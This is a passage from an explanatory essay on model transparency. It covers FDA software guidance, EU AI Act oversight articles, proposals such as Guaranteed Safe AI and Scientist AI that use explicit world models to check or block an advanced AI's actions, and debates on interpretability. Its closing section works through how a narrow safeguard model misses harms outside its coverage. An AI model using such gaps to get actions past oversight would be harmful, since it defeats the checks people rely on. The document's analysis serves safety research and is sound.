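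The FDA does not require a transparent model, although the last criterion seems to favour one. It recommends that developers describe in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm, which data they used and how well it performed in clinical studies. Its examples of acceptable approaches include expert panels, statistical models and machine learning. The FDA applies the same standard however complex the software is, and even if the algorithm is a trade secret.

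Other recommendations are easier to meet with a Bayesian network. FDA wants the software to point out missing or unexpected inputs. It also says that a doctor will better understand the software's recommendation if it is clear how the software applied its logic to the patient. A network can show how each finding changed a probability, and it can still give an answer when a result is missing. FDA adds that some developers may need to test whether users can review the basis for a recommendation in practice. Such a test could provide some of the missing evidence about c.

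Transparency cannot exempt software for urgent decisions from FDA oversight. The FDA reasons that a doctor in a hurry has no time to review the basis for a suggestion and is more prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions. This bias can lead people to follow bad advice or to do nothing because no alert appeared. For example, software that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours cannot avoid enforcement, although software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease from a few routine measurements can.

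According to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the 2022 guidance addressed urgency under the third criterion, and the revised guidance moved it to the fourth. Covington considers the overall approach to urgent decisions unchanged and notes that the FDA still has not said when a decision counts as time-critical.

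These criteria would probably divide the systems discussed earlier as follows:

| Software | Probable status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pathfinder, if a pathologist enters the features | Could be exempt | It lists possible diseases for a professional to consider |
| A neural network that reads the tissue slide | Device | It analyses a medical image |
| The trauma network, on a patient's arrival | Device | The decision is urgent |
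| A sepsis alarm in intensive care | Device | The decision is urgent |
| Babylon's diagnostic app | Device | It advises patients directly |

The two transparent systems for emergencies get no exemption, although researchers have argued most strongly for Bayesian networks in uses such as these. Device status puts software under the FDA's oversight but does not ban it, and an opaque model can pass if its maker meets the requirements for devices.

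### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, including many that affect people's access to jobs, credit or public services. Three of its articles bear directly on transparency:

- Article 13 requires providers to design these systems so that the organisations that use them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions that cover accuracy and known limitations.
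- Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.
- Article 86 gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation when an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk systems to make a decision that significantly affects them. The explanation must cover the role of the system and the main elements of the decision.

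None of these articles requires a transparent class of model. Article 13 uses the word "transparent", but it measures transparency by whether users can interpret and use the output, which is closer to what earlier sections call understanding. A provider could try to comply by using a neural network with good documentation and added explanations. If an added explanation gave the wrong reasons for a refused loan, as Rudin warns it might, the applicant probably would not have received the meaningful explanation that Article 86 requires. A bank with a small, transparent model could more easily show that its explanation was true.

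Article 15 separately requires an appropriate level of accuracy. The Act does not say how much accuracy a provider may give up to make oversight easier, so providers have to make that judgement themselves and defend it.

Articles 13 to 15 do not yet apply to high-risk systems. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

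The FDA's fourth criterion and Article 14 both rely on people to catch errors, but neither sets a minimum share that they must catch. A system could meet both requirements on paper even if people caught almost none of its errors (c close to zero).

### Explicit models as a check on advanced AI

Some researchers want to use explicit probabilistic models to oversee AI systems that are too capable and complicated for people to check directly. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a three-part design in which the AI itself can stay opaque. A world model predicts the effects of the AI's actions. A safety specification defines which effects are unacceptable. A verifier then checks, if possible by mathematical proof, that the AI will meet the specification according to the world model.

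The quality of the guarantee depends on the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues rank an opaque simulator learned from data near the bottom of the options. Probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, even if machine learning helped create them. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded work on this approach through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple led.

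In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a related system called Scientist AI, which would have no goals of its own. One part would generate theories that explain the available data, and another would answer questions by weighing those theories. As a safeguard, the system could estimate the probability that another AI's planned action would cause harm, and block the action if that probability was too high. Bengio founded a nonprofit organisation, LawZero, in 2025 to develop the idea.

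Keeping several theories makes the estimate more cautious. Suppose one theory has a probability of 0.9 and gives an action a 0.1% chance of causing harm, while another has a probability of 0.1 and gives it a 20% chance. The action looks nearly safe under the most probable theory alone, but the weighted average chance of harm is 2.1%. People could in principle read the theories, but neural networks would do much of the finding and weighing, so Scientist AI would not be transparent throughout.

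Both papers mainly propose research. Neither shows that anyone can build an accurate world model for the settings in which advanced AI would act.

### Would a large enough network be any easier to read?

The most direct objection is that an explicit model of the whole world would be as hard to read as a neural network. The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn argues in *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023) that neural networks are hard to understand mainly because of what they learn. A model that predicts all kinds of human text has to represent almost everything people write about. 1a3orn expects that any other kind of model that predicted text as well as GPT-4 would also be very hard to interpret.

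The post also argues that the alternatives may not exist. Brains and the most successful AI programs both consist of huge numbers of simple connected units, while decades of work on hand-designed systems produced nothing as general. Matrices may also be relatively easy to study compared with other systems of this kind. Researchers can read every number in them, rerun them exactly and change them at will, which is impossible with a brain. In one experiment, researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

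Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, similarly denies that probabilistic models in general are more interpretable than neural networks. One of Pearl's networks, which he discusses, does look easy to interpret. In it, the season affects both rain and a sprinkler, and either can make a pavement wet and slippery.

The pump network shows how much readers rely on labels. If an algorithm had learned it and called the variables N1, N2 and N3, its table would still give N3 a probability of 0.9 when N1 is true and N2 is false. A reader could do the same calculations but could not compare the 0.9 with the plant's log. The hidden Markov model with 32,768 unnamed states has the same problem on a larger scale.

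In the comments on Wentworth's post, one reader agrees that learned probabilistic models and neural networks differ more in degree than in kind, but is unsure how large or important the difference is. Another thinks the post's title goes too far. A difference in degree could still matter, because if an explicit model needed a thousand variables where a neural network needed a million weights, experts might be able to identify the variables one by one.

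Several commenters replying to 1a3orn question whether readable alternatives are out of reach. One finds the argument close to self-contradictory, because if researchers can translate a neural network into a readable description, then a readable program for the same task exists, and people could try to write it directly. 1a3orn answers that a program may exist and still be almost impossible to find. Researchers can convert many neural networks into decision trees that give exactly the same outputs, but an algorithm trying to learn such a tree from data might never finish.

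Another commenter points to chess, where programmers wrote readable rules for evaluating positions. These rules worked reasonably well and might have improved further if researchers had kept working on them, but developers replaced them with neural networks, which were more accurate.

In a third reply, a commenter agrees that fully readable systems are unlikely to succeed but puts more blame on the structure of neural networks. Their units often help represent several unrelated things at once, which would make them hard to interpret even in a simple domain. 1a3orn conceded that the post had made interpretation sound easier than it is.

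The most practical suggestion in the discussion of *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* is to keep the neural networks but connect them in fixed, deliberate ways, with narrow channels between them. For example, developers might train the part that predicts the world separately from the part that judges outcomes. 1a3orn supports this and expects it to help, but doubts that designers can divide a capable system very finely. As with the earlier combinations of neural detectors and a graphical model, people could inspect what passes between the parts, but not how each part produced it.

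The objection from scale is weaker when the world model covers only one task. A safeguard for an AI that runs a water plant needs to represent pumps, pipes and alarms, but can leave out most of what a language model knows. Aviation engineers already test collision-avoidance systems with explicit models of this kind, though the example of sudden climbs showed how much an error about rare events can matter.

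A narrow model also misses harms that involve anything it leaves out. Suppose 1,000 of the actions an AI proposes would do harm, and the world model covers the causes of 900 of them. If the safeguard blocks 99% of those 900, nine get through, along with the 100 that the model doesn't cover. Improving the safeguard's accuracy on the harms it covers could prevent at most nine of these 109. To prevent the rest, the designers would have to add the missing causes, and each addition makes the model larger and harder to read.
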